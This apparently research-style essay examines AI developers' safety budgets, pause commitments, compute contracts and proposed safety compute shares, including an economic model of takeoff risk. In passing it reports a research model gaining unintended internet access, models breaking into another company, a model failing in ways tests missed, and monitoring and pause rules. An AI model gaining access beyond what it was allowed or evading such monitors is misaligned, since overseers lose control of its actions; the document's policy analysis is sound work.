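*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists ten main takeaways from the company's prospectus, covering its cash, profits, compute commitments and control by its founders, but none gives an amount for safety spending. Mowshowitz cares a great deal about safety and would probably have highlighted a safety budget if the prospectus had given one prominently. This is only indirect evidence that the prospectus gives no such budget, since a long filing could contain a figure that he thought less important.

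Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic was playing down both the dangers of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A company selling shares has a reason to do this, because investors may see safety as an expense that reduces their returns. It has the opposite incentive when it talks to regulators or safety researchers. A total for safety spending would be more believable if the company gave every audience the same figure, especially in a filing, where a false figure could lead investors to sue.

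According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, about a hundred times the likely annual cost of its safety compute, though it has also promised to buy a great deal of compute.

Anthropic has also published a 2026 Public Benefit Report, which it says reviews its work for the public. Delaware law requires public benefit corporations to report to shareholders on their public purpose at least every two years, but lets the board choose the standards for measuring progress. A company can therefore meet the requirement by describing its research, without publishing a safety budget. If Anthropic included its total safety spending in each report, defined the same way every time, outsiders could track how it changes.

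### Money for outside research

Developers are more open about the money they give to others. The Future of Life Institute reports that Google DeepMind's AI Safety Research Fund distributes $5 million to $15 million a year. In February 2026 OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund the UK AI Security Institute created for independent research. That would pay 17 to 25 researchers for a year at the base salaries OpenAI was advertising in July.

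The OpenAI Foundation has pledged much more. This nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business before the 2025 restructuring and now holds a large stake in it. In its reply to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI said the Foundation had made an initial commitment of $25 billion to health and to technical solutions for "AI resilience". On 24 March 2026 the Foundation promised to invest at least $1 billion of this within twelve months. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba moved to the Foundation to lead its work on AI resilience, which includes independent testing, industry standards and basic safety research.

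The $1 billion pledge meets much of the first part of the resource test because it has an amount and a deadline. The twelve months end in March 2027, so it is too early to say whether the Foundation has kept the pledge. OpenAI did not say in its reply how the money would be split between AI resilience and health, so the amount for safety research is unknown. It also gave no deadline there for the $25 billion commitment.

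Critics of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, including former employees, argued that the nonprofit's job was to control the company and that grants could not make up for weaker control. Much of the Foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI's value, so it has a financial interest in the company's commercial success. The grants are also poor evidence of what OpenAI would give up for safety. They don't require the company to move any chips away from capability research, and it could close another safety team while the Foundation continued to make large grants.

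The Foundation also has a reasonable case. It can still appoint the company's directors, so it is more than a grant-maker. OpenAI presents the money as part of its commitment to the wider safety community. Independent testers can be more credible than a company that tests its own models, and outside researchers work on problems that no single developer has much reason to pay for. The grants could do a lot of good, but they should be counted separately from OpenAI's own safety budget.

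### Where the evidence agrees and conflicts

Staff counts and publications are most clearly consistent for xAI, which had two or three safety staff by one count and no papers on the Future of Life Institute's list. The evidence shows that the other leading developers have real safety teams, but these are a small part of companies whose sales staff are growing quickly. Neither staffing data nor financial accounts reliably show what share of staff or spending any of them devotes to safety.

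The evidence conflicts on which leading developer does the most safety work. By Olson's count, OpenAI had more safety staff than Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. Yet the Future of Life Institute's list of safety papers includes 86 from those two companies and 28 from OpenAI. OpenAI may have more safety staff working on products and misuse, who publish less, or it may share less of its research. The staff count may also be wrong.

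OpenAI has also been hiring safety specialists while closing safety teams. This would make sense if it were moving from long-term research toward testing and protecting the models it sells, a shift that Altman and Brockman described in 2024. But the projects it listed for the Future of Life Institute include research on models that scheme against their developers, and it published five safety papers in the first five months of 2026, slightly ahead of its 2025 pace. Staff numbers for each project, this year and last, would show whether the long-term work is shrinking.

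## Have developers accepted the cost of stopping?

A promise to stop training a dangerous model is a resource commitment, because a developer that keeps it must go on paying for chips, staff and data centers while the model that was supposed to cover those expenses earns nothing. Unlike a safety team, which costs a fairly predictable amount every month, the promise costs nothing until the developer has to keep it, and may then cost more than years of safety research.

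Suppose Larch stops training its next model for three months. It rents its research chips for $60 million a month under a contract it can't cancel, so it still owes $180 million in rent. The new model would have earned $50 million a month in profit, so the delay costs another $150 million. If Larch can use half the chips to serve more customers with its existing models, it might get back $60 million. The pause would then leave it $270 million worse off, and it would need $120 million in cash to get through. If it has only $80 million in the bank, its managers will be under great pressure to decide that the model isn't dangerous.

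### Anthropic's promise to afford a pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to pause training whenever its ability to build more capable models outstripped its ability to follow the safety procedures those models required. It also promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training" or a long delay between training and release. Its partners would keep their access to existing models in the meantime, so a pause would not have cut off the revenue from those models.

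Under the policy, Anthropic would pause training if a model came close to a danger level before the safeguards for that level were ready, and resume once they were. It would test for dangerous abilities every three months, and also each time a model's effective compute (which counts better methods as well as more chips) had grown fourfold. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of the policy and said it was adopting the policy unilaterally.

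But Anthropic's funding promise didn't specify an amount. The company didn't say how long a pause it could afford, how much cash it would hold, or whether new chip contracts would have to allow for a pause. A reserve equal to six months of costs, for instance, would have been easy to state, and a board member could have checked it.

The table follows the promise through three versions of the policy.

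| Version | When Anthropic would stop | How it would prepare | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Whenever safeguards fell behind the model's abilities | Manage plans and finances to support a pause | An extreme emergency, in consultation with governments |
| 2.2, May 2025 | If a new model matched one that needed stronger security, until that security was in place | Warn "internal stakeholders" and run drills | Another developer crosses a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards |
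| 3.4, July 2026 | If it has a clear lead, or if its competitors have strong safeguards and it has not matched them | No clause on funding | Any other situation, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

The funding promise probably disappeared in October 2024, sixteen months before the revision that made the news. It had been one of the policy's "procedural commitments". The changelog records that version 2.0 changed several of these, but doesn't mention this one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) covers pauses in its sections on restricting training and on governance, but neither section includes a promise to fund them.

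The only resource figure in Version 2.2 was Anthropic's expectation that its stronger security standard would require roughly 5 to 10 percent of employees to work on security or closely related tasks. This was not a minimum, but outsiders could have compared it with a headcount. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) omits the figure and instead makes one officer responsible for ensuring that the policy has "sufficient resources".

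### The February 2026 revision

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to halt development whatever other companies did. Anthropic now promises a delay only for models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and only in two situations. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong case that its model is safe, and Anthropic has not yet matched their precautions.

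Neither situation covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. A developer may lose the most by pausing in such a race, and the next few years could plausibly look like one.

Anthropic's main reason is that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one stopped while the others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from an AI governance research institute, gives a second reason. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. Larch had the same incentive when it tested for biological dangers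 with two specialists instead of six.

Semafor also quotes a "board member" who wrote that the new system avoided "tying [ourselves] to the mast", a reference to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him up so that he could not steer toward the Sirens. The writer was probably Holden Karnofsky, who, according to GovAI, led the development of the new version. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving his own views, he wrote that he expected some people to be upset by the move away from "binding ourselves to the mast". Karnofsky is an Anthropic employee who once sat on OpenAI's board, so "board member" is probably Semafor's mistake.

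Karnofsky argued that Anthropic had never bound itself so tightly, because it could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He accepted that people could easily have got a different impression. A critic commenting on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* replied that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company that tightly. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the commitments Anthropic abandoned include a promise not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. He adds that Karnofsky was not at the company when it made those commitments.

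Karnofsky is right about the text, at least for version 2.2, and the critic's account may also be true. If so, Anthropic got some of its credit because its employees described a stronger promise than the one its lawyers could have pointed to in the document. Many people also understood OpenAI's compute pledge as stronger than its wording, taking it to cover a fifth of all the compute the company would ever buy.

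The revision trades commitment for flexibility, which is easier to defend for long pauses than for short ones. A developer that stopped for two years while its competitors continued could well have no influence over the most dangerous models, so it would be unwise to promise such a pause regardless of circumstances. The same argument hardly applies to a pause of a few weeks. Anthropic could have kept a short minimum pause for any model that crossed a threshold before its safeguards were ready, then decided what to do after that.

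The old policy also had an exception that Anthropic didn't need to broaden. Version 2.2 let the company lower its requirements if another developer crossed a threshold without proper safeguards and posed a serious risk to the world. In return, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall danger and "invest significantly" in persuading the US government to act. This exception was close to ideal because it specified both when Anthropic could use it and what the company would have to do in return. Version 3.4 says that the situation behind the change, in which one developer pauses while careless ones carry on, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic changed the rule because it expected trouble, which is more honest than breaking it in a crisis, but nobody saw whether the company would have kept its original promise when doing so became expensive.

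### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI had made less of pausing than Anthropic, but it was OpenAI that stopped some of its training in 2026. It did so twice.

| | First pause | Second pause |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Two weeks; announced on 18 August | 20 September to 1 October |
| What came before | The Hugging Face break-in in July, and worrying test results for a model called Astra on 7 August | A research model gained limited access to the internet |
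| What stopped | Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, on the latest models intended for release | Training and evaluation of the most capable models |
| What continued | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Presumably, work on less capable models |

The details of the second pause come from OpenAI's own account, *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that the company used the first pause to strengthen its research environments, attack them in tests and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after the two weeks. That may have been the bigger sacrifice, though OpenAI didn't say how long the hold would last.

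Neither account gives the cost of the pause, and the 20 percent overhead that OpenAI announced in August is for monitoring, not stopping. A rough upper limit is $430 million to $860 million. This assumes that OpenAI still had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, used half of them for research and left all of those idle for two weeks, which would have wasted about 286 million chip-hours at $1.50 to $3.00 each. OpenAI probably had more chips by August, but it also kept many of them busy, so the true cost could be far lower. The cost of releasing models later is harder to estimate.

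OpenAI doesn't seem to have fallen far behind its competitors by pausing. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic struggled in the third quarter relative to OpenAI and others, and gives the quality of Astra as one reason. OpenAI's first pause took place in that quarter, and its second began then too. This suggests that a developer can stop for a few weeks without losing the lead to a less careful competitor, but two short pauses can't show what would happen to a company that stopped for six months.

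Sam Altman presented the first pause as keeping an old promise, writing that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outran safety, in a post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But a developer that had never meant such a promise might also have paused after its models broke into another company. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public, and a second break-in then would have been disastrous.

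A pause that a developer makes before anyone is hurt or angry is much better evidence of a prior commitment than one made after a public incident. Suppose outsiders think there is a 50 percent chance that a developer takes its promises to pause seriously. After a public break-in, a serious developer might have a 95 percent chance of pausing, and a developer that isn't serious might have a 70 percent chance. A pause should then raise outsiders' confidence to only 58 percent. If the developer instead pauses because of an internal test that nobody outside knew about, and the chances are 80 and 20 percent, their confidence should rise to 80 percent.

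OpenAI's first pause falls somewhere between these two cases. Constantin reports that the Astra results contributed to the decision, because OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in its safety framework. That looks like a company following its own rule, but the dates may not fit. On 18 August, eleven days after the results, OpenAI described the two-week pause in the past tense. If the pause was over by then, it must have begun before the results came in, and they can only explain why OpenAI extended its precautions.

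In another case, OpenAI cut off access to a model before the public knew of a problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the model, which could work on hard problems for long periods and had been given to a limited number of staff. It failed in ways that OpenAI's tests had not caught, so the company paused access and used the failures to write new tests. OpenAI gave up little by pausing, because few people were using the model, but it was under less outside pressure to do so.

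OpenAI has since made a more specific promise about stopping. Its monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they must pause the training run or evaluation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which Astra, or any model at or above the level of one called Sol, uses tools.

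This rule specifies a trigger, a deadline and the people who must act, so the company's own records would show whether staff followed it. False alarms also cost money. If a large run uses 100,000 chips, each hour lost to one wastes $150,000 to $300,000. Managers could make the system less sensitive to save that money, so it would be worth publishing the number of alerts along with the number of pauses.

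In August, Anthropic said that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, Axios writes. That may have been correct, since the problems had occurred at OpenAI. Still, it was OpenAI that paused, although Anthropic had once promised to do so. The wording of the two companies' policies would have been a poor guide to which one would pause.

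### Contracts that assume growth

Developers have also made firm promises to their suppliers, which make stopping harder. Mowshowitz, citing Anthropic's prospectus, puts the company's commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion and expects it to need more. In November 2025, Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. That included $250 billion for Microsoft's cloud and a reported $300 billion for Oracle's. The two totals are not directly comparable, because Altman's is a year old and some of the deals behind it were letters of intent or depended on later milestones.

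These sums are far larger than the cost of a short pause, but Anthropic also had its $131 billion in cash, and its operations brought in more cash than they used in the first half of 2026. In the third quarter it had revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent, which implies costs of about $15 billion, including nearly $10 billion for compute.

Suppose that during a pause Anthropic's revenue stayed at the third-quarter rate of $67 billion a year and its other costs at about $20 billion. If the $800 billion fell due evenly over ten years, the company would lose about $33 billion a year and could last four years on its October cash. If it fell due evenly over five years, the company would lose $113 billion a year and run out in about 14 months. The real schedule is probably less even than either of these, and customers might leave for newer models. Still, Anthropic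 could evidently pay for a pause of several months. It could pause for several years only if it could get out of some of its contracts.

How much a developer would lose by stopping depends on contract terms that a headline total doesn't show. A developer can usually drop a letter of intent or an unused option at little cost. A "take-or-pay" contract is much harder to get out of because the customer owes the money whether or not it uses the chips. Suppliers may agree to defer payments, but many of them have borrowed to build the data centers and must repay their own lenders.

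Reselling the compute has a more basic problem. If the whole industry stops together, competitors will be trying to sell too, and prices will collapse. A developer that stops alone would get a better price, but its most likely buyers are competitors, who would use the chips to move faster and undermine the purpose of the pause.

Using the research chips to serve customers is a better option. Reinforcement learning consists largely of running a model many times and scoring its attempts, so chips that do this can generally run finished models too. Research took about 60 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025. Moving all of that to customers would give Anthropic two and a half times as much compute to serve them. Its revenue grew by 45 percent in the third quarter, a rate Mowshowitz considers disappointing. If demand for compute kept growing that fast, customers would fill the extra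 capacity in about seven months. Demand might grow more slowly, since part of that growth comes from new models, but the research chips need not stay idle for long. Some of them could also go to safety research.

A developer could still pause under these contracts, but their larger effect is to add pressure to release new models. A developer that has promised suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars needs its revenue to keep growing, and new models are the most obvious way to achieve that. Detailed provisions for pausing in a safety framework would be more convincing if the supply contracts also allowed the developer to defer deliveries during a pause.

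### A call to slow down from a company that is speeding up

In September 2026, Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down together. His first concern, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. Anthropic filed a prospectus a month later, and Mowshowitz reads it as making clear that the company will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. He describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed.

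Then, on 5 November, METR published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, the comparison period given in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's staff had spent eleven weeks studying performance data on released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and had interviewed about 15 employees. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it.

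The factor of two is uncertain. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes models from other developers. Performance may also improve faster on tasks with clear answers than on messier work. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

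Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy sets an early warning threshold at twice the normal rate of progress, if automated research is plausibly a large part of the cause and the trend seems likely to speed up further. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up progress by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the company was less certain in a private version, where it estimated a figure only slightly under two and considered a higher one plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

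Anthropic would not have to stop even if it declared the threshold crossed. It would have to submit any heavily redacted risk report to outside review, but it would have to delay only if it also had a clear lead or its competitors had stronger safeguards. The revised policy was meant to remove the incentive to deny that a model had reached a threshold. An estimate just under two could mean that some of that incentive remains, or only that the true figure is close to two and hard to measure.

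Critics can fairly call Anthropic inconsistent, because it asks for a slower industry while it accelerates, tells investors that it must automate its own research and has promised its suppliers $800 billion. Its call for everyone to slow down is also weak evidence of commitment, since Anthropic gives up nothing unless other developers agree.

The other reading is that Anthropic faces a collective problem it can't solve alone. The table gives made-up values for what Larch would gain in each case.

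| | Others slow down | Others race |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere Larch slows down | 4 | 0 |
| Sincere Larch races | 3 | 2 |
| Insincere Larch slows down | 4 | 0 |
| Insincere Larch races | 5 | 2 |

A sincere Larch and an insincere one both race when the others do, so we can't tell from a developer's speed in a race whether it is sincere. They behave differently only when the others slow down, because the sincere Larch then slows down too, while the insincere one takes advantage. On this view, either kind of company would have accelerated in 2026 as Anthropic did, and Amodei could be sincere in everything he said.

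But the contracts can change the outcome. Suppose that slowing down would also leave Larch paying for compute it couldn't use profitably, at a cost of 1.5. The sincere Larch would then get 2.5 from slowing down with the others and 3 from racing, so it would race even if everyone else had stopped. A developer that expects to join a slowdown therefore has good reason to negotiate, before it signs, the right to defer its purchases if one happens. It could also say which competitors would have to slow down too, what evidence of this it would accept and how long its own slowdown would last. Anthropic's policy requires "strong evidence" about all its relevant competitors but doesn't name them or describe the evidence, so the company will have to decide for itself whether the conditions for slowing down have been met.

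## What safety share has been proposed, and what would it cost?

Amodei wants the industry to slow down, partly to give safety researchers more time. That leaves open how much compute or money their work should get, and who should give up those resources.

Three public proposals set the safety share at a quarter or a third, but of different totals, so the amounts they call for differ much more than the fractions do.

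### A third of research or a quarter of everything

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. These budgets include salaries and chips but not the cost of serving customers. "Ethical use" covers more than the severe risks in most safety frameworks, so a company could presumably count work on bias or privacy.

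Spending a third of AI research money on safety would mean one dollar for safety for every two spent on other AI research. The figure is a judgment about priorities, not an estimate of how much money safety researchers could use well. The same concerns could justify a quarter or a half.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, suggested much stricter legal minimums in *How to pace the US frontier*. Developers would have to use, for example, 70 percent of all their compute to serve outside customers and 25 percent for "transparent" safety research, leaving 5 percent for capability research. They would publish the code and results of the safety research, and could also donate the compute for it to outside nonprofits. The group is confident that such strict limits would be worthwhile once AI can fully automate software engineering.

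The group offers the 70 and 25 percent figures as examples and doesn't derive them. The plan slows AI down by leaving only 5 percent of compute for capability research, and a high enough minimum for either of the other uses would have the same effect. The 25 percent is therefore mainly a good use for compute taken from capability research. The group gives a better reason for starting the safety minimum at about 5 percent, which is that this share is low enough to do no harm even if companies in effect spent it all on capabilities. Regulators would raise the minimum once they saw it was producing safety research.

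ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, gives the most explicit calculation. The post, on the forum LessWrong, asks for the 25 percent by the time models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests, and for more after that. GPT-6 Astra scores 169. ptd admits that a quarter is far too little at such a late stage, but thinks companies might accept it and that it would set a precedent.

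According to ptd, nuclear plants often spend 20 to 30 percent of their capital costs on safety, and the 25 percent is the midpoint of that range. But much of that spending pays for equipment, which is closer to a developer's filters and monitors than to its research. Plants also pay for this equipment before the reactor starts, so the comparison, if sound, supports spending the money before models become dangerous.

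The score of 205 comes from comparing damages. ptd puts the cost of the Chernobyl disaster at $700 billion, and the cost of the worst AI attack so far, on the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in 2026, at $3 billion to $6 billion. Chernobyl was therefore 117 to 233 times as costly, or about seven to eight doublings. If danger doubles every 5 points, starting from the score of Astra, the strongest public model at the time of the attack, models would reach Chernobyl's level at a score between 203 and 208.

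ptd calls the 5-point assumption heavily simplified, and the result depends on it. If danger doubled every 3 points, the trigger would be about 190. If it doubled every 8 points, the trigger would be about 227, well past the 210 at which ptd expects AI to outperform top experts at nearly everything.

The table compares the proposals by applying them to one hypothetical company. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) assumes a developer that gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. The table treats the one-third proposal as a share of research compute and ptd's one-quarter proposal as a share of all compute.

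| Proposal | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Safety's share of research compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 5% | 45% | 9% |
| One third, taken from capability research | 37% | 18% | 45% | 33% |
| One third, taken from customers | 50% | 25% | 25% | 33% |
| ptd's quarter, taken from capability research | 30% | 25% | 45% | 45% |
| AI Futures Project | 5% | 25% | 70% | 83% |

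At Anthropic's rate of spending in the third quarter of 2026, devoting a third of its research compute to safety would cost roughly $5 billion to $8 billion a year, and devoting a quarter of all its compute would cost about $10 billion a year. Anthropic's own estimate of 6 percent of research compute implies $1 billion to $1.4 billion a year.

### How Gan's model works

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models one developer during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top experts at virtually all mental work. The period lasts 18 months at full speed. The developer's compute doubles every six months and is divided among capability research (x), safety research (s) and customers (i), so that x + s + i = 1.

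The rate of capability progress is proportional to the square root of the compute used for capability research. It also depends on the productivity of the AI doing the research, which rises tenfold over the period. Halving the share of compute that goes to capability research therefore slows progress by 29 percent rather than 50, and delays the end of the period by 4.1 months.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S. Each month adds σ × (½ + ½√(s/0.05)), where s is the safety share and σ is the amount learned in a month at the starting share of 5 percent. Half of the learning at that starting share needs no dedicated compute, because a developer also learns by studying the models it has already deployed. The other half has diminishing returns, so doubling the safety share to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

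In the model, catastrophe means a permanent loss of human control over AI. Part of the risk builds up with every month spent at a dangerous level of capability, and part comes from each step to a higher level. Safety knowledge multiplies both parts by e^(−S). The total risk over the whole period is the cumulative hazard, H, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

A regulator chooses the shares that minimize this chance, within two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months, or about 2.1 months of average service. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay might let a rival overtake the developer.

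### Should customers or capability research give up the compute?

Safety researchers can get the same chips from capability research or from customers, but taking them from capability research also delays more powerful models. That gives safety researchers more time before each dangerous level of capability arrives, though the world also spends longer at each level. In Gan's baseline, the benefit of the extra research time outweighs the harm of the longer exposure, so a percentage point of compute taken from capability research reduces the hazard by 25 percent more than one taken from customers.

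The delay also hurts customers, who wait longer for better models. They may also wait longer for chips, because the developer needs compute for capability research until the takeoff period ends and could then use it to serve customers. Finishing late hurts customers much more if they can use all of those chips than if the chips suit only training.

The table converts Gan's figures into days of average service. It shows the effect of raising safety's share of compute by one percentage point from 14.8 percent.

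| | Taken from customers | Taken from capability research, if customers can use the freed chips later | Taken from capability research, if they can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in total hazard | 3.8% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Service lost | 6.9 days | 11.6 days | 6.5 days |
| Cut in hazard per day of service lost | 0.55% | 0.41% | 0.73% |

Taking compute from customers and taking it from capability research are equally good options when customers can use 63.5 percent of all compute after the takeoff period. Customers are the better source if their share is higher than that, as in the table's middle column, where they would get 95 percent. Capability research is the better source if customers' share is lower, as in the last column, where it would stay at 45 percent.

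In Gan's baseline, it is therefore better to take compute from customers, as long as the freed chips can be used. If capability research starts with more than 64 percent of compute, it is better to take the compute from that research, because the developer then loses less time for each percentage point it gives up. Anthropic's prospectus indicates that paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. At least 73 percent went to research, model development, internal use and free users. Gan concludes that at such a company the compute should come from capability research. That is probably right, although free users and internal work could take up enough of the 73 percent to bring capability research below 64 percent.

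"Cheaper" here means cheaper for customers. The model has no prices or profits, so it can't show which source a developer would prefer.

### What would a larger share achieve?

The largest constant safety share the service limit allows is 14.8 percent of compute. With all the extra compute taken from customers, that share lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. The other rows below apply Gan's equations to different shares, again taking all the extra compute from customers. The last column starts from Gan's milder assumption of a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed.

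| Constant safety share | Service lost over 18 months | Chance of catastrophe | Under the milder assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 75% | 25% |
| 10% | 1.0 months | 65% | 20% |
| 14.8% | 2.1 months | 58% | 16% |
| 25% | 4.6 months | 46% | 12% |
| 40% | 9.5 months | 34% | 8% |

The first month of lost service reduces the chance of catastrophe by about 10 percentage points. As the safety share rises from 25 to 40 percent, each further month of lost service reduces it by only about 2 points.

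A share that changes over time does better at the same cost. Gan's best plan with a single change gives safety 25.8 percent until capability is 30 percent of the way to its endpoint, which takes about twelve months. Safety's share then drops back to 5 percent for the last six months. This plan reduces the chance of catastrophe to 52 percent. A plan with twelve stages reduces it to 51 percent, or to 14 percent under the milder assumption. Also allowing cuts to capability research improves on the twelve-stage plan by less than one percentage point.

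In the model, safety spending is lowest just before AI becomes most powerful, because knowledge gained early protects against all the danger still to come. Customers' compute is also worth less early on, when AI systems are weaker, so moving it to safety then sacrifices less value.

The 25.8 percent in that plan is about a third of the developer's research compute, close to both the one-third proposal and ptd's quarter. The similarity is a coincidence, because the 25.8 percent follows from the 11.5 percent limit Gan chose for lost services. A regulator willing to accept a larger loss would fund more safety research and take more of it from capability research.

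### Which figures have data behind them?

The 75 percent comes from the AI Futures Project, which offered it "for the sake of example". In the same example, strict limits on risk, enforced by outside assessors, might reduce the chance to 40 percent. Gan treats that 40 percent as the result of a different policy, an initial 12-month pause during which safety research continues, and sets σ so that the model reproduces it.

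Gan therefore assumes in the model that safety research is effective, so the results can't be evidence that it is. If a pause reduced the chance of catastrophe only to 50 percent, the chance under the twelve-stage plan would be 58 percent instead of 51. If a pause reduced it to 30 percent, the chance under the plan would be 43 percent. The fall from 25 to 14 percent isn't separate support either, because Gan gets it by lowering the original hazard and keeping the same proportional benefit from a pause.

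Some data support the other inputs. Anthropic's quarterly bill for compute and infrastructure quadrupled in the year to mid-2026, reaching $5.56 billion. That matches a doubling every six months, though Gan regards this as a fast case. The 5 percent starting share for safety is roughly in line with Anthropic's one-week estimate. But nobody has measured how much safety knowledge is gained without spending on safety, how quickly returns to safety compute diminish, or how the danger is spread over the takeoff period. Gan describes the results as a conditional scenario built from judgments about risk.

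The most questionable assumption may be that AI makes capability research ten times as productive but doesn't speed up safety research at all. Spending early could stop being best if safety research became more than about 3.2 times as productive over the period. The AI Futures Project expects smarter AIs to help with alignment, which is one reason it wants most of the extra time near the end.

Some of Gan's conclusions depend less on these guesses. The 63.5 percent threshold is the same whether the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 5 or 90 percent, so people who disagree about the danger could still agree on who should give up the compute.

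### Committing before anyone knows what works

Gan also uses 13 versions of the model to examine what a regulator loses by fixing a constant share before learning how safety research works. In some versions, safety research is less productive, or its findings apply poorly to stronger AI models.

In the ten versions where safety research doesn't also improve capabilities, the fixed share does almost as well as the best constant share a fully informed regulator could choose. At the baseline limit on lost services, the difference is at most 0.15 percentage points. The regulator already knows how much compute it can devote to safety without exceeding that limit, and using nearly all of it is the right choice in every version.

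If safety work also advances capabilities, fixing the safety share in advance can lead to a loss of up to 5.9 points. This assumes that each unit of safety compute contributes a fifth as much to capabilities as a unit of capability research. Better models then arrive sooner and customers lose less, so an informed regulator would have set a higher safety share.

This is weaker support for fixed shares than it sounds. Gan compares the fixed share only with other fixed shares, and the twelve-stage plan beats the best of those by 6.7 points. Even the best available share can also achieve little. If safety research is a quarter as productive as the baseline assumes, the chance of catastrophe is 97.9 percent at full speed, and the fixed share only reduces it to 96.8 percent.

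### Is a fixed share a good idea?

Because safety research has diminishing returns, each additional point of compute achieves the most when the safety share is low. That is a good reason not to set the share very high, but a weak reason to leave it near 5 percent. Capability research has diminishing returns too. By Gan's equations, raising the safety share from 5 to 10 percent with compute taken from capability research would delay the end of the takeoff period by about 18 days.

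A shortage of skilled people is a more serious problem. Suppose a fifth of Larch's researchers work on safety and use about 6 percent of its research compute. If Larch raised safety's share of compute to a third without hiring anyone, the average safety researcher would go from using about a quarter as much compute as the average capability researcher to using twice as much. Some would have no good use for that much.

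The one-third proposal partly avoids this problem, because a company can spend a budget on salaries and training. A compute minimum could rise gradually while the company hires. Some safety work, such as running better monitors, also relies much more on chips than on staff, and AI agents can now do part of the research.

A quota might also encourage weak projects. If Larch must use 25 units for safety but has good ideas for only 15, it can use the other 10 to repeat old tests on larger models. Larch would meet the quota, but its customers would lose 10 units of service with almost no gain in safety. Developers would waste less if they could save unused compute for later or, as the AI Futures Project suggests, give it to outside researchers.

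The opposite failure has already happened at OpenAI, where the Superalignment team had projects but couldn't get the chips to run them. A modest minimum safety share would have protected that team. Other developers could still spend more on safety, much as people can save more than the minimum under the savings rule of Amador and colleagues.

Dean and Larsen would limit capability research rather than set a minimum for safety research. In their example of a company that slows down, non-capability research rises from 4 to 11 percent of compute, but most of the freed compute goes to customers. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the most rapid phase of AI progress by a year. Under a cap, companies have no safety quota to fill with weak projects, but safety research might not get any of the freed compute.

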